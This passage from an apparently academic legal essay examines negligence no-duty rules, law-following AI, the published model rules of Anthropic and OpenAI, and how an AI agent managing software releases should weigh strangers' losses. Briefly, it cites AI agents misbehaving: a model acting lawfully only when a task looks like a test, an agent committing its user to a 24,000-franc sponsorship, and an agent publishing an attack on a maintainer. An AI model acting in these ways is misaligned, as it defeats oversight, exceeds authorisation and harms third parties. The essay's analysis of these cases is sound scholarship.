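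It is less certain that courts would follow Geistfeld when a precaution prevents both kinds of loss. Porat imagines a precaution that costs 7 and prevents 5 of physical harm and 5 of emotional harm. He is "not certain" whether skipping it would be negligent, although his introduction treats emotional harm as something the law requires people to consider. The haulage company's $500 detour raises the same problem. If the restaurants' lost trade counts, skipping the detour is careless, and the bridge's owner can recover the cost of repairs even though the restaurants get nothing. If it doesn't count, the bridge's owner can't recover either.

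Geistfeld's account implies that the owner loses. He reasons that a jury can't decide whether someone took reasonable care until the duty element has settled which risks matter. The logic is persuasive, but he argues from the structure of a negligence claim rather than from decisions in mixed cases. The *Restatement* comment he quotes describes no-duty rules as "withholding liability", a phrase that would also describe an exemption from payment.

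### Reasons for care outside tort law

Even if Geistfeld is right, he has shown only that tort law doesn't require the steam company to protect the shops. A no-duty rule doesn't forbid the company from fitting the seal. Its operating permit might require the seal, or the company might have decided to avoid closing streets when it can do so cheaply.

Geistfeld's defence of the narrow duty leaves room for such reasons. He suggests that courts limit the duty so that scarce resources go first to people at risk of physical harm. This would be a sensible priority even without courts. An agent with only $600 to spend should repair the pipe that might kill someone before the pipe that might close a street. But if the company can afford both repairs, the priority gives the agent no reason to neglect the second pipe. Geistfeld also describes emotional harm as a clear example of an irreparable injury,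 so its exclusion from the duty can't mean that money would repair it.

Some no-duty rulings do rely on the burdens of ordinary life. In his earlier article, Geistfeld compares decisions about people who serve alcohol at home. In 1984 New Jersey's highest court held that hosts who knowingly give more alcohol to a drunk guest about to drive can be liable to anyone the guest then injures. The hosts in that case said they had served two or three scotches, but an expert estimated that the guest had drunk the equivalent of thirteen drinks. In 1993 the Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise the same duty, partly because hosts can't reliably tell who is drunk. It cited a study in which only half of the drivers above a common legal limit showed any signs of intoxication.

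That difficulty would exist even without courts, and it is a good reason not to expect hosts to examine every guest. It does not excuse a host in Texas who has watched a guest finish thirteen drinks. The ruling removes the tort duty even then, but the people on the road are in as much danger as they would be in New Jersey. If the host asked an AI agent to unlock the guest's car, the agent would have good reason to refuse and offer to call a taxi.

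## Law-following AI and the published rules for AI models

An AI agent that refuses to unlock a drunk guest's car in Texas is more careful than Texas tort law requires the host to be. People who write rules for AI agents have to decide how far beyond the law an agent should go, and some scholars would have them rely mainly on the law itself. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law-review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that an agent should serve its principal loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", an equally loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it.

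### Which laws bind the agent

Laws today bind people and organisations, so the law-following AI proposal would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. Agents wouldn't have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws to include, but they rank the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and "basic tort law" well above niche rules, and murder well above jaywalking. Basic tort law surely includes the duty of reasonable care. It is unclear whether it also includes no-duty rules, which are exceptions to that duty, so applying the proposal to them is an inference.

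The agent could also sometimes do things that might turn out to be illegal. The law is often unclear, and legal systems develop partly because some people disobey. In a later conference report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) add that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. If software checked every website for breaches of European privacy law, rules that regulators rarely enforce would suddenly have real effects, perhaps harsher than legislators intended.

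O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their proposal is strongest in government, where immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. This matters for no-duty rules because the proposal is meant above all for places where victims often can't recover damages, such as the medical examiner's office in *Lauer*.

They mention pure economic loss only when they suggest that the law could be changed to make an agent's developer or deployer pay for such losses if the agent caused them by acting criminally or otherwise unlawfully. The restaurants beyond the bridge might then recover if the haulage company's agent had sent the truck down a road closed to tall loads. But if the short route was legal and the agent was merely careless in choosing it, the change wouldn't help them, and the suggestion doesn't settle whether the agent should have considered them.

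### Predicting the court

When the law is unclear, an agent could work out its duties for itself. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, because that ties its view of the law to people with the authority to settle it. The idea goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1897, three decades before he decided *Robins Dry Dock*, he wrote that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" of what a court will do to someone who acts in a certain way.

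Predicting how courts would rule gives a bad result when a no-duty rule applies. Suppose a factory uses asbestos, and its agent is deciding whether to spend $300 on a leaflet warning workers' families about the dust on the workers' overalls. The agent treats an omission as illegal if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that a court would hold the factory liable for it. It is 95 per cent sure that leaving the families unwarned is careless. But the state's courts have ruled that employers owe these families no duty, and the agent sees only a 2 per cent chance that they will reverse that ruling. The chance of liability is therefore at most 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9 per cent, so the agent does not treat the omission as illegal.

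If the agent were certain that the omission was careless, the figure would rise to 2 per cent, but no higher, however deadly the dust, because the claim fails unless the rule changes. The agent concludes that it may save the $300. The same calculation applies to any well-settled no-duty rule, whatever the court's reason for it, so an agent that learns its duties only by predicting liability will treat all of these rules as permission.

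Delaware's highest court changed its position on such claims after nine years. A predicting agent there might have withheld the leaflet until then, even though the asbestos was just as dangerous before the change. The agent's conduct would also vary by state. It would weigh a neighbour's lost income in New Jersey, where the courts let an airline sue over its closed terminal, but ignore it in New York.

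A new ruling would also change the conduct of AI agents much faster than that of people, who may keep taking a precaution out of habit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change the law for every law-following agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel would dilute the influence of one eccentric judge, but it would do less about a no-duty rule from a state's highest court, which has the last word on that state's tort law.

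### The limits of prediction

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge problems with prediction. Many legal rules bind the US executive branch but are unlikely ever to reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. The City Charter's order to hand over records, which no court enforced in *Lauer*, is similar. An agent that asked what would happen if the examiner kept quiet would have correctly predicted that the city would win.

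They would also forbid the agent to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or obtaining a presidential pardon. These might change who wins, but not whether the conduct was legal. Federal judges already work under a similar limit. When they apply unsettled state law, they predict how the state's highest court would rule, and they may not base that prediction on the swing judge being easy to bribe. These restrictions make the agent's predictions more honest, but they don't help the families in the asbestos example, whose claim would fail even in an honest court.

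The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues comes closer to the difficulty when it calls predicting judgments useful but "not the whole picture", because explanations play a crucial role in law. In *Lauer*, a prediction that the city wins is far less useful to an examiner than a prediction of the opinion, which would include the majority's description of the examiner's silence as misconduct.

The henchman resembles Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because it lets him foresee what will happen to him. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to behave more like Hart's insider, who accepts a legal rule as a standard for his own conduct. They claim only that developers can build an AI system to act as if it held this attitude, not that it can really hold it. An agent that predicts what a fair court would decide is somewhere between the bad man and the insider.

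| Situation | AI henchman | Agent that predicts a fair court | Agent that accepts legal duties as binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless risk to a bridge whose owner seldom sues | Takes the risk | Takes care | Takes care |
| Careless risk to tenants who can't sue over a blackout | Takes the risk | Takes the risk | Depends on how it reads the ruling |
| Official duty that no court is likely to enforce | Ignores the duty | Has no ruling to predict | Performs the duty |

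In the first row, the predicting agent is better than the henchman because it asks what would happen if the owner did sue. That question makes no difference in the second row. The insider in the last column can also fail there, because accepting the law as binding doesn't tell an agent what the law is. If it believes that "no duty" means "no obligation", it will neglect the tenants and see nothing wrong with doing so.

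Predicting what a court would do is still the right way to answer some questions. If an agent can't tell whether a statute on motor vehicles covers delivery robots, it is sensible to predict how a court would read the statute. O'Keefe and colleagues think this may be so even if Holmes was wrong about what law is. An agent should also predict the outcome when its principal wants to know who could sue. The utility's agent should report that the tenants' claims would fail, and decide separately how much care the tenants are due.

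### An immune king, an unelected judge and a company director

Lawyers are used to the idea that someone can act unlawfully without facing any legal consequences. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, gives the example of the King of England. Even if nobody can prosecute the king, we can still call something he did unlawful by asking what the consequences would be if he had no immunity. O'Keefe uses this example to support a "fictive" approach to AI agents, on which an agent has broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have. He also argues that real legal duties are better in some cases, chiefly because agents will do things that no human could, such as working through many copies of themselves. This makes it harder to compare agents with humans, but the king example still shows that conduct can be unlawful without legal consequences.

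*Lauer* shows why it is harder to recognize a wrong behind a no-duty rule than behind an immunity. Immunity did not protect the city in that case, but the father still lost because the city owed him no duty. A court can grant immunity while accepting that the defendant did wrong, but a finding of no duty denies part of what makes the conduct a wrong against the claimant.

One can still apply O'Keefe's question to the no-duty rule itself by asking what would remain without it. For Julius Strauss, who fell on the stairs during the blackout, the ordinary duty to take care not to injure people would remain. The court made an exception to that duty, so Con Edison's position seems rather like the king's. For the restaurants, very little would remain without the rule for bridge accidents, because there is no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss. A draft European code of practice that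 O'Keefe and colleagues quote would separate the two cases in a similar way. It described an AI model as lawless if it acted without reasonable regard to the "legally protected interests of affected persons". The law protects Strauss from physical injury in many ways, but it hardly protects a restaurant from losing customers through someone else's carelessness.

The constitutional scholar Lawrence Sager made a related argument about American judges in 1978. Judges uphold almost any economic regulation that has a conceivable rational basis, partly because they are unelected and reluctant to overrule legislators on such matters. Sager argued that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection still binds legislators in full where judges stop enforcing it, so a legislator should still ask whether a regulation treats people fairly. He confined the argument to cases where judges hold back because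 of their limited role. If they hold back because the guarantee doesn't cover the matter, it places no further obligation on the legislator. The sorting question is similar because it also separates reasons about courts from reasons about conduct.

Company law has a version of the same gap. In 1993, Melvin Eisenberg distinguished the standard of conduct, which tells directors how to act, from the standard of review, which judges apply afterwards. Directors are supposed to make decisions with reasonable care, but American courts generally leave a decision alone if the directors were honest, informed and free of conflicts and the decision was not irrational. One reason is hindsight, since a sensible gamble that failed can look careless in court. A director who concluded that any decision short of irrational was good enough would be confusing the standard of review with the standard of conduct.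 Importantly for law-following agents, this leniency does not cover directors who deliberately make a company break the law, who, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, violate their duty of good faith.

These comparisons are of limited help with negligence. The Constitution's text doesn't change when judges decline to enforce it, and courts tell directors to take care even while reviewing their decisions leniently. In negligence, however, judges created the duty of care and can withdraw it, often without saying how the defendant should have behaved. No-duty rules also protect defendants more completely. A director can still be liable for an irrational decision, but Con Edison defeated Strauss's claim despite a finding of gross negligence.

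Sager's argument therefore fits best where a legislature imposed the duty and a court only refused to allow suits over it, as with the City Charter or the statute requiring prompt opening of drawbridges. A law-following agent has to obey those laws. For judge-made duties, Geistfeld may be right that a no-duty ruling removes the loss from the standard of care. An agent shouldn't tell its principal that negligence law requires what the court declined to require. If it protects people like the asbestos workers' families, it needs to make clear that its reason is the danger to them, or some other law, and that tort law has left the matter open.

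### The case for stopping where the law stops

When an AI agent goes beyond what the law requires, many of the values it acts on will in practice come from the company that trained it. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is a good reason to prefer the law. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse soldiers when asked for German soldiers of 1943, and it refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. Google said it had been trying to show a range of people and had got it wrong. Many critics thought the company was pushing its employees' politics on everyone else.

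Laws in a democracy have a better claim to obedience than ethical principles do. Elected representatives pass them, independent judges interpret them, and people widely agree on where to find them. A court can settle a disagreement about what a law means, but nobody has the authority to settle one about ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want alignment research to focus on the law wherever obeying the principal isn't enough.

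The argument would apply to no-duty rules as follows. Judges have considered whether a haulage company should be liable for the business restaurants lose when a bridge closes, and have decided that it shouldn't. Congress made an exception for oil spills and could make one for bridges. If the company tells its agent to take the short route, which is legal, it may reasonably object to losing $500 because of a software developer's views on what it owes restaurants.

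Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks, in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, that the claim about legitimacy is only partly true. Laws fall behind social change and can embody the biases of powerful groups, and an agent may work in several countries whose laws conflict. No-duty rules have the further weakness that judges draw the line, when Cuéllar himself thought in the Porter Ranch case that legislators were better placed to do so. The ruling was a legitimate decision about damages, but it is a stretch to treat it as a democratic decision that the shops' losses don't matter.

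The argument is much stronger against an agent that overrides its principal than against one that uses discretion it already has. If the company has ordered the short route, the agent would be replacing a lawful choice by the people paying for the trip with its developer's values. If the company has only asked for a sensible route, someone has to decide what "sensible" means, and leaving the restaurants out is as much a choice as including them. Even then, the agent can mention the $2 million and let the company decide. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this, since they don't claim that the law should be the only constraint on agents or that agents should do no moral reasoning of their own.

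Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid. One that follows the spirit has to work out what a law is for, which she thinks raises the same moral disagreements the proposal was meant to avoid.

This is half right for no-duty rules. Someone needs legal understanding to see that a fear of too many lawsuits is a reason about courts, but they don't need a view about how much restaurants matter. A socialist and a libertarian could both see it. They might well disagree about how much the restaurants' loss should weigh once the court's reason is set aside, and the law can't settle that.

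### What Anthropic tells its models

AI companies have already had to answer this question in the rules they publish for their models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models. They ask the model to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. That comparison alone would require the model to avoid only the harms that the codes prohibit. But they also ask the model to take care in helping with actions that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", and they mention in passing that many of Claude's values are not required by law.

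Anthropic's published rules for Claude list harms to the world, including financial harm to third parties, separately from legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic itself from Claude's actions. A no-duty ruling would leave the first cost unchanged but reduce the second, since a restaurant that can't sue the haulage company will probably have trouble suing the software company too.

The document also says that harm to many people is generally worse than harm to a few. In *Strauss*, by contrast, the breadth of the harm counted against the victims. Other items on the list overlap with considerations that passed the sorting question, such as how likely the harm is and whether those affected consented to the risk.

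None of this requires Claude to prevent every loss it can. Askell and colleagues want it to avoid actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits, but they stress that refusing to help has downsides too. They hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. It should give businesses the benefit of the doubt when an instruction has a plausible commercial reason and little potential for harm. If it has serious doubts, it should normally raise them or decline the task, preferably before starting, rather than take drastic action on its own.

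The document doesn't discuss negligence law in these terms, so its application to the truck has to be inferred. A Claude-based agent that is free to choose the route should take harm to the restaurants into account. The expected harm is $2,200 and the detour costs $500, so the case for the detour looks clear. If the company told it to take the short route, the agent would probably point out the risk and then comply. The document doesn't specify how much weight a stranger's money should get relative to a principal's, so how much of its principal's money an agent may spend on extra care remains open. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

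### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, requires models to comply with applicable laws and states that they "must not engage in illegal activity". The blogger thezvi lists this in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* among the platform rules, which outrank developer and user instructions. However, if a court has ruled that nobody owes the restaurants a duty, carelessly closing the bridge to their customers may break no law. In that case the rule would not apply, and the agent would have to look elsewhere in the document for guidance.

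The Model Spec's preamble states its goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says these include preventing models from causing serious harm "to users or others", without suggesting that the others must be able to sue. It also says that the preamble isn't a direct instruction to the model. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and the company doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users.

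OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes on other subjects, such as how models should deal with teenagers and questions that rest on false premises.

An agent built on these rules would have good grounds to protect someone like Strauss, because a fall down a dark staircase is serious harm. It would have weaker grounds than a Claude-based agent for spending a haulage company's money to protect restaurants. A $2 million loss is serious, but the chance of it is only one in a thousand, and an agent that tried to make the city better off at its principal's expense would be pursuing the sort of goal that OpenAI reserves for itself. Both companies treat harm to other people as a concern separate from breaking the law, which an agent that only predicts court rulings can't do.

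### How models judge carelessness

Published rules matter only if models can apply them, and applying a rule about reasonable care requires judging what is reasonable. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes a study that compared how language models and human jurors judge whether skipping a precaution was negligent. Most scholars think the answer should depend mainly on costs and benefits, as in Hand's formula. Both the jurors and the models gave much more weight to how common the precaution was. In other comparisons, models matched people on some legal judgments and differed on others, sometimes depending on the model.

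If models judge care by custom, a no-duty rule can influence them even when they have never read it. Haulage companies don't pay for restaurants' lost trade, so they have little reason to take detours that protect it, and such detours are presumably rare. A model that goes by what other companies do will judge the short route reasonable. In this way, the court's worry about a flood of claims will have shaped the model's idea of carelessness. To avoid this, an agent would have to determine whether drivers skip a precaution because it doesn't work or only because nobody makes them pay for the resulting losses.

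Agreement with jurors is also weak evidence about how a model interprets no-duty rules, because judges decide whether there was a duty. A model could agree with jurors in every case and still treat harm to people who can't sue as unimportant.

Some scholars would hold AI agents to a higher standard than human behaviour. One proposal mentioned in the workshop report would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. That test would identify an unusually dangerous agent, but the average depends on which injuries are recorded. If the figures came from lawsuits or insurance claims, they would leave out most of the harm covered by no-duty rules, and an agent could look safe by shifting its risks onto people who have no claim.

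How a developer teaches a rule may matter as much as what the rule says. Askell and colleagues prefer to explain their reasons to the model because they think training on narrow behaviour can change its broader idea of itself. In their example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Training a model to ignore anyone who can't sue seems to carry a similar risk.

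Some experimental evidence supports teaching models reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct on a test built from fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a very different task from the test. Training on cases resembling the test also improved the score, but that improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

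The experiments didn't involve tort law, but they suggest how a developer might train and test a model on the no-duty rules. One version of the model could learn only the results of no-duty cases, and another could also learn the courts' reasons. Researchers could then give both versions new tasks in which some of the people at risk are like the blackout tenants, whom the courts turned away because there were too many of them, and others are like a shop that loses customers to a better one. The tasks would have to be disguised, because Hernandez Delgado warns that a model may behave lawfully only when a task looks like a test. A model that had understood the reasons would protect the tenants and let the better shop compete, but one that had learned only the results would probably ignore both groups, since neither can sue.

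## A faulty software update: four ways to instruct an AI agent

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, a cybersecurity program from the company CrowdStrike, crashed millions of Windows computers. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, according to *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, which delayed some 1.3 million customers, and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

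A company could put an AI agent in charge of releases like this one. The agent would have to decide how much to spend to avoid an outage, and whether to count the losses of people who have no contract with the company and no way to sue it.

### Who could sue CrowdStrike

Eight stranded travellers brought a class action against CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. Their alleged losses included the cost of new flights, hotels, clothes, medication and a house-sitter, as well as used vacation days and lost wages. One traveller also alleged anxiety, chest pains and headaches. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Congress wanted to prevent differing state rules, and the court held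 that the bar also covers claims against a company whose software airlines rely on. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The passengers then asked all of that court's judges to review the decision (Chiem 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

Neither court decided whether CrowdStrike had been careless or owed the passengers a duty. Without the federal statute, the rule against recovery for pure economic loss would probably have applied to most of the passengers' claims, since a hotel bill is a financial loss caused by the failure of someone else's computers.

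The statute gives an engineer no reason to skip a test. It stops state law from replacing competition between airlines, and testing an update doesn't impose state law on anyone. The district court also reasoned that vendors liable for disrupted flights would probably charge airlines more, but that increase would come from liability and would disappear if nobody could sue.

Delta, which had a contract with CrowdStrike, sued in Georgia for more than $500 million. Judge Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss in May 2025. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, but the trade site Transportation Today headlined its story *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived. But the contract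 limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, so CrowdStrike's lawyers expect the company to pay no more than single-digit millions. CrowdStrike told investors in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Ellerbe also rejected Delta's arguments against applying Georgia's economic loss rule. That rule stops a party to a contract from using tort law to recover losses that the contract governs, so it resembles Farnsworth's septic-system example more than the closed bridge. Ellerbe observed that Delta and CrowdStrike were both "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have avoided the rule by agreement. Delta could have asked for a higher limit or bought insurance, as United Airlines did. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that, by United's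 account, all but one of its cyber insurers paid for its outage losses. The passengers had no chance to bargain with CrowdStrike, and many had probably never heard of it.

Delta's agreement to limit damages is a good reason to leave some of the loss with Delta, but a customer that accepts such a limit has not agreed to receive untested software. Delta alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to Ellerbe's ruling as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. If so, even an agent that cared only about damages should have run the test, because it would have cost almost nothing. Whether an agent counts strangers' losses matters for more expensive precautions.

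### Four instructions

None of these lawsuits concerned how an AI agent should behave, so what follows is an inference, and the figures are invented. Suppose a security company has an agent manage its releases. An outage would cost customers $50 million, which they could recover from the company. It would also cost strangers $1 billion, which they could not recover. Of that $1 billion, $400 million would go to the strangers' competitors, for example when a shop's card readers fail and its customers buy from the shop next door.

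The agent can choose a staged rollout, which sends the update to a small share of machines first and costs $200,000. It can also pay $800,000 for extra testing on the many kinds of computers customers use. The two precautions catch different faults, and each lowers the chance of an outage by one in 1,000.

The company might give the agent any of four instructions:

| Instruction | Loss counted | Expected benefit of each precaution | Staged rollout ($200,000) | Extra testing ($800,000) |
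|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only: count what people could recover | $50 million | $50,000 | No | No |
| All losses: count everyone's losses | $1.05 billion | $1.05 million | Yes | Yes |
| Net losses: ignore limits that rest on courts' problems, but subtract rivals' gains | $650 million | $650,000 | Yes | No |
| Ask first: report the figures to the company | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |

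The claims-only agent saves the company $200,000 by skipping the rollout, but leaves an expected net loss of $650,000 in place, so people as a whole are $450,000 worse off. The all-losses agent makes a smaller mistake in the opposite direction by paying $800,000 for testing that prevents $650,000 of net loss, a waste of $150,000.

The net-loss instruction depends on the economic explanation of *Robins Dry Dock*, which treats one firm's gain as offsetting another's loss. Under the rights account, the strangers had no right to the trade they lost, so none of the $1 billion counts. An agent that followed the rights account would use the $50,000 figure and skip both precautions, like the claims-only agent.

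The rights account and the claims-only instruction would lead to different choices if the outage physically injured people. Suppose the crashed computers delay treatment at hospitals, and the resulting injuries to patients make up $200 million of the strangers' loss. Suppose also that a court has refused such claims because there would be too many. The patients have a right not to be injured through carelessness, so under the rights account the agent counts $250 million in losses. Each precaution is then worth $250,000, and the agent should choose the staged rollout. The claims-only agent would still skip it.

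### Asking the company

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law and economics of agency to AI and asks when and how often an agent needs to inform its user or seek consent. A familiar problem is that an agent often knows more than the person it works for. In this case, the agent knows that an outage would cost strangers $1 billion, and the company's managers may never have thought about those strangers.

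The agent needn't ask the company about every precaution. On these figures, it should take any that costs less than $50,000 and skip any that costs more than $1.05 million, whichever way it counts the losses. The choice of instruction can make a difference only between those amounts. An agent that releases several updates a day could ask the company once for a general policy and ask again only when the facts change.

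An AI agent has good reason to ask before spending someone else's money. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao thinks courts should ask where an agent departed from what its user authorised. An agent that spent $800,000 on extra testing without permission might fall short of that standard, even if the testing was worthwhile.

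Authorisation alone doesn't protect strangers, though. A company could authorise a release without a staged rollout, and the agent could follow that instruction exactly and still expose other people to a $1 billion loss. In another of Yao's examples, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had allowed it to write blog posts and had not reviewed that one. The maintainer had authorised nothing, so what the operator permitted can't be the only measure of how the agent should have treated him.

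Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers to build agents that check constraints, are open about what they know, confirm important steps as they go, and keep logs. Logs could help here by recording the agent's estimate of the strangers' loss and the company's reply. Yao also discusses a California statute, AB 316, that stops developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself. But removing a defence doesn't create a duty, so a shop that the economic loss rule bars from suing would still have no claim.

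An obvious weakness of asking first is that the company may say no. If it cares only about damages, it will make the same choices as the claims-only agent. But many companies have other reasons to avoid an outage. CrowdStrike's share price fell 32 per cent in the 11 days after the outage, a loss of $25 billion in market value, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). If an outage would cost the shareholders in the example the same amount, removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would be worth $25 million to them, about 31 times the price of the extra testing.

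By the end of January 2026, CrowdStrike had also recorded about $178 million in legal and other expenses related to the outage, after insurance, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. Insurance covered the settlements it had offered to customers, which were too small to affect its results. So an agent that counted only damages could serve even a selfish company badly.

Still, the share price is only a rough guide. Investors may have overreacted, and part of the fall may have reflected lawsuits that have since failed. Delta was still using Falcon in 2025, while it was suing CrowdStrike. A small supplier whose code sits inside another firm's product might not suffer at all, since few people would know whom to blame. A description of the company's own interests is therefore a useful part of the agent's report, but it can't replace an estimate of what strangers would lose.

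If the company still refuses the rollout, the agent would usually have to accept this as a lawful decision about the company's own money, for the same reasons of legitimacy that favour following the law. If hospital patients were in danger, the agent would have much stronger grounds to decline the job.

### The cost of being more careful than competitors

The company might object that extra care will lose it business. Suppose it protects 10 million computers and makes 12 releases a year that call for a staged rollout. The rollouts cost $2.4 million a year, or 24 cents a computer. They reduce customers' expected losses by only $600,000 a year, or 6 cents a computer, because most of the benefit goes to strangers. A rival that skips the rollouts can charge 24 cents less per computer, which leaves its customers 18 cents better off.

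The objection has some force even without courts. If careful companies lose all their customers to a careless one, they close and the strangers still have no protection. But a hospital is unlikely to choose its security software over a difference of 18 cents, and the agent should estimate how many customers would leave before it treats competition as a reason to skip the rollout. The agent could also suggest that the company support an industry standard, which would make its rivals bear the same cost.

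If an agent subtracts a neighbouring shop's gain when it counts the harm from a shop's lost sale, it must treat its own company's lost sales the same way. When a customer leaves for another security company, that company gains most of what the agent's company loses, so the agent can't count the whole lost sale as a loss to society. It may still give the sale extra weight out of loyalty to its company, but it should say openly that loyalty is the reason. Otherwise the company could present its ordinary interest in profit as a neutral calculation.

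### Caution that leaves people exposed

Delaying a security update can be dangerous because attackers may exploit the weakness it would fix. Suppose a staged rollout takes a day longer, and each day of delay carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that does $2 billion of harm. The delay then costs $200,000 in expected harm, which raises the full cost of the rollout to $400,000. The rollout is still worth doing on the net-loss figures. If attackers are already using the weakness and the chance rises to one in 1,000, the delay costs $2 million and the agent should release the update at once.

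An agent that counts only legal claims can misjudge this choice, just as it could misjudge load shedding on a power grid. If most of the attack's victims couldn't sue, the agent might delay an urgent update to protect the company from a smaller claim.

The all-losses instruction could make an agent too cautious more generally. A company that used it would have to exclude losses caused by fair competition, such as those of the rival water-filter seller.

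### When the estimates are wrong

An agent can't know that a staged rollout lowers the chance of an outage by exactly one in 1,000, but as with the gas company's safety valve, a rough estimate may be enough. On the net-loss figures, the rollout is worth its $200,000 cost if it lowers the chance by at least one in 3,250, so the agent could overestimate the effect threefold and still be right to use it. The estimate of rivals' gains could also be far off, because the rollout would remain worthwhile unless those gains exceeded $850 million of the strangers' $1 billion loss.

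The choice about extra testing is more sensitive to the estimates. The testing would be worth its $800,000 cost if the rivals' gains were $250 million instead of $400 million, or if it lowered the chance of an outage by one in 800 instead of one in 1,000. The agent should therefore focus on checking the figures for the testing, or show the company both possibilities, and proceed with the rollout.

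The size of an outage also depends on how well other people have prepared for it. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing computers and said Delta had turned down help. Some travellers have sued Delta too, and Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that a federal judge has let them revive some of their claims.

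The agent should include these differences in its estimate. If it knows that a large customer has poor backups, it should expect a longer outage, even if a court would later put much of the blame on that customer. Splitting the blame between two companies does not reduce the harm to a passenger stranded at an airport. The agent could warn the customer about its backups, which might prevent more harm than another round of testing.

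Managers could also abuse the uncertainty. A manager who wants to release an update today might press the agent to lower its estimate of the strangers' loss until the rollout no longer looks worthwhile. The agent can report a range if it is unsure, but it shouldn't change the range to suit the decision. If the manager thinks the release is worth the risk, the log should record that judgment as the manager's.

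### One instruction in a million agents

A developer may give the same instruction to every copy of its agent. Suppose a million agents each make one such decision a year, with the earlier amounts divided by 100,000. A $2 precaution and an $8 precaution would each prevent 50 cents of recoverable loss and $6.50 of net loss. If all the agents follow the claims-only instruction, their principals save $2 million by skipping the cheaper precaution, but expected losses to people as a whole rise by $6.5 million. If they all follow the all-losses instruction, they spend $8 million on the more expensive precaution to prevent the same $6.5 million in expected losses.

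Repetition makes both kinds of mistake larger, so it isn't a reason to ignore strangers. But it makes a shared error more dangerous. A million human managers would misjudge rivals' gains in different directions, and many of their errors would cancel out, but identical agents may all make the same error. If rivals actually gain $9 of every $10 that strangers lose, each $2 precaution prevents only $1.50 of net loss, and a million agents that each buy one waste $500,000 in total.

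Like a careful software company, the developer can give the instruction to a small share of its agents first, see which precautions they buy, and correct the estimates before giving it to the rest. It can also let principals adjust the weight their agents give to strangers' losses, within limits that protect people from injury. That would partly answer the complaint that a software developer has no mandate to decide how much everyone else spends on strangers.

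Some problems appear only when many agents do the same thing. A customer's agent can sensibly wait to install an update while other customers go first, but if every agent waits, nobody discovers the fault and every computer stays open to attack. A vendor could solve this by paying some customers to go first, on machines they can quickly restore.

### Whether extra care creates a duty

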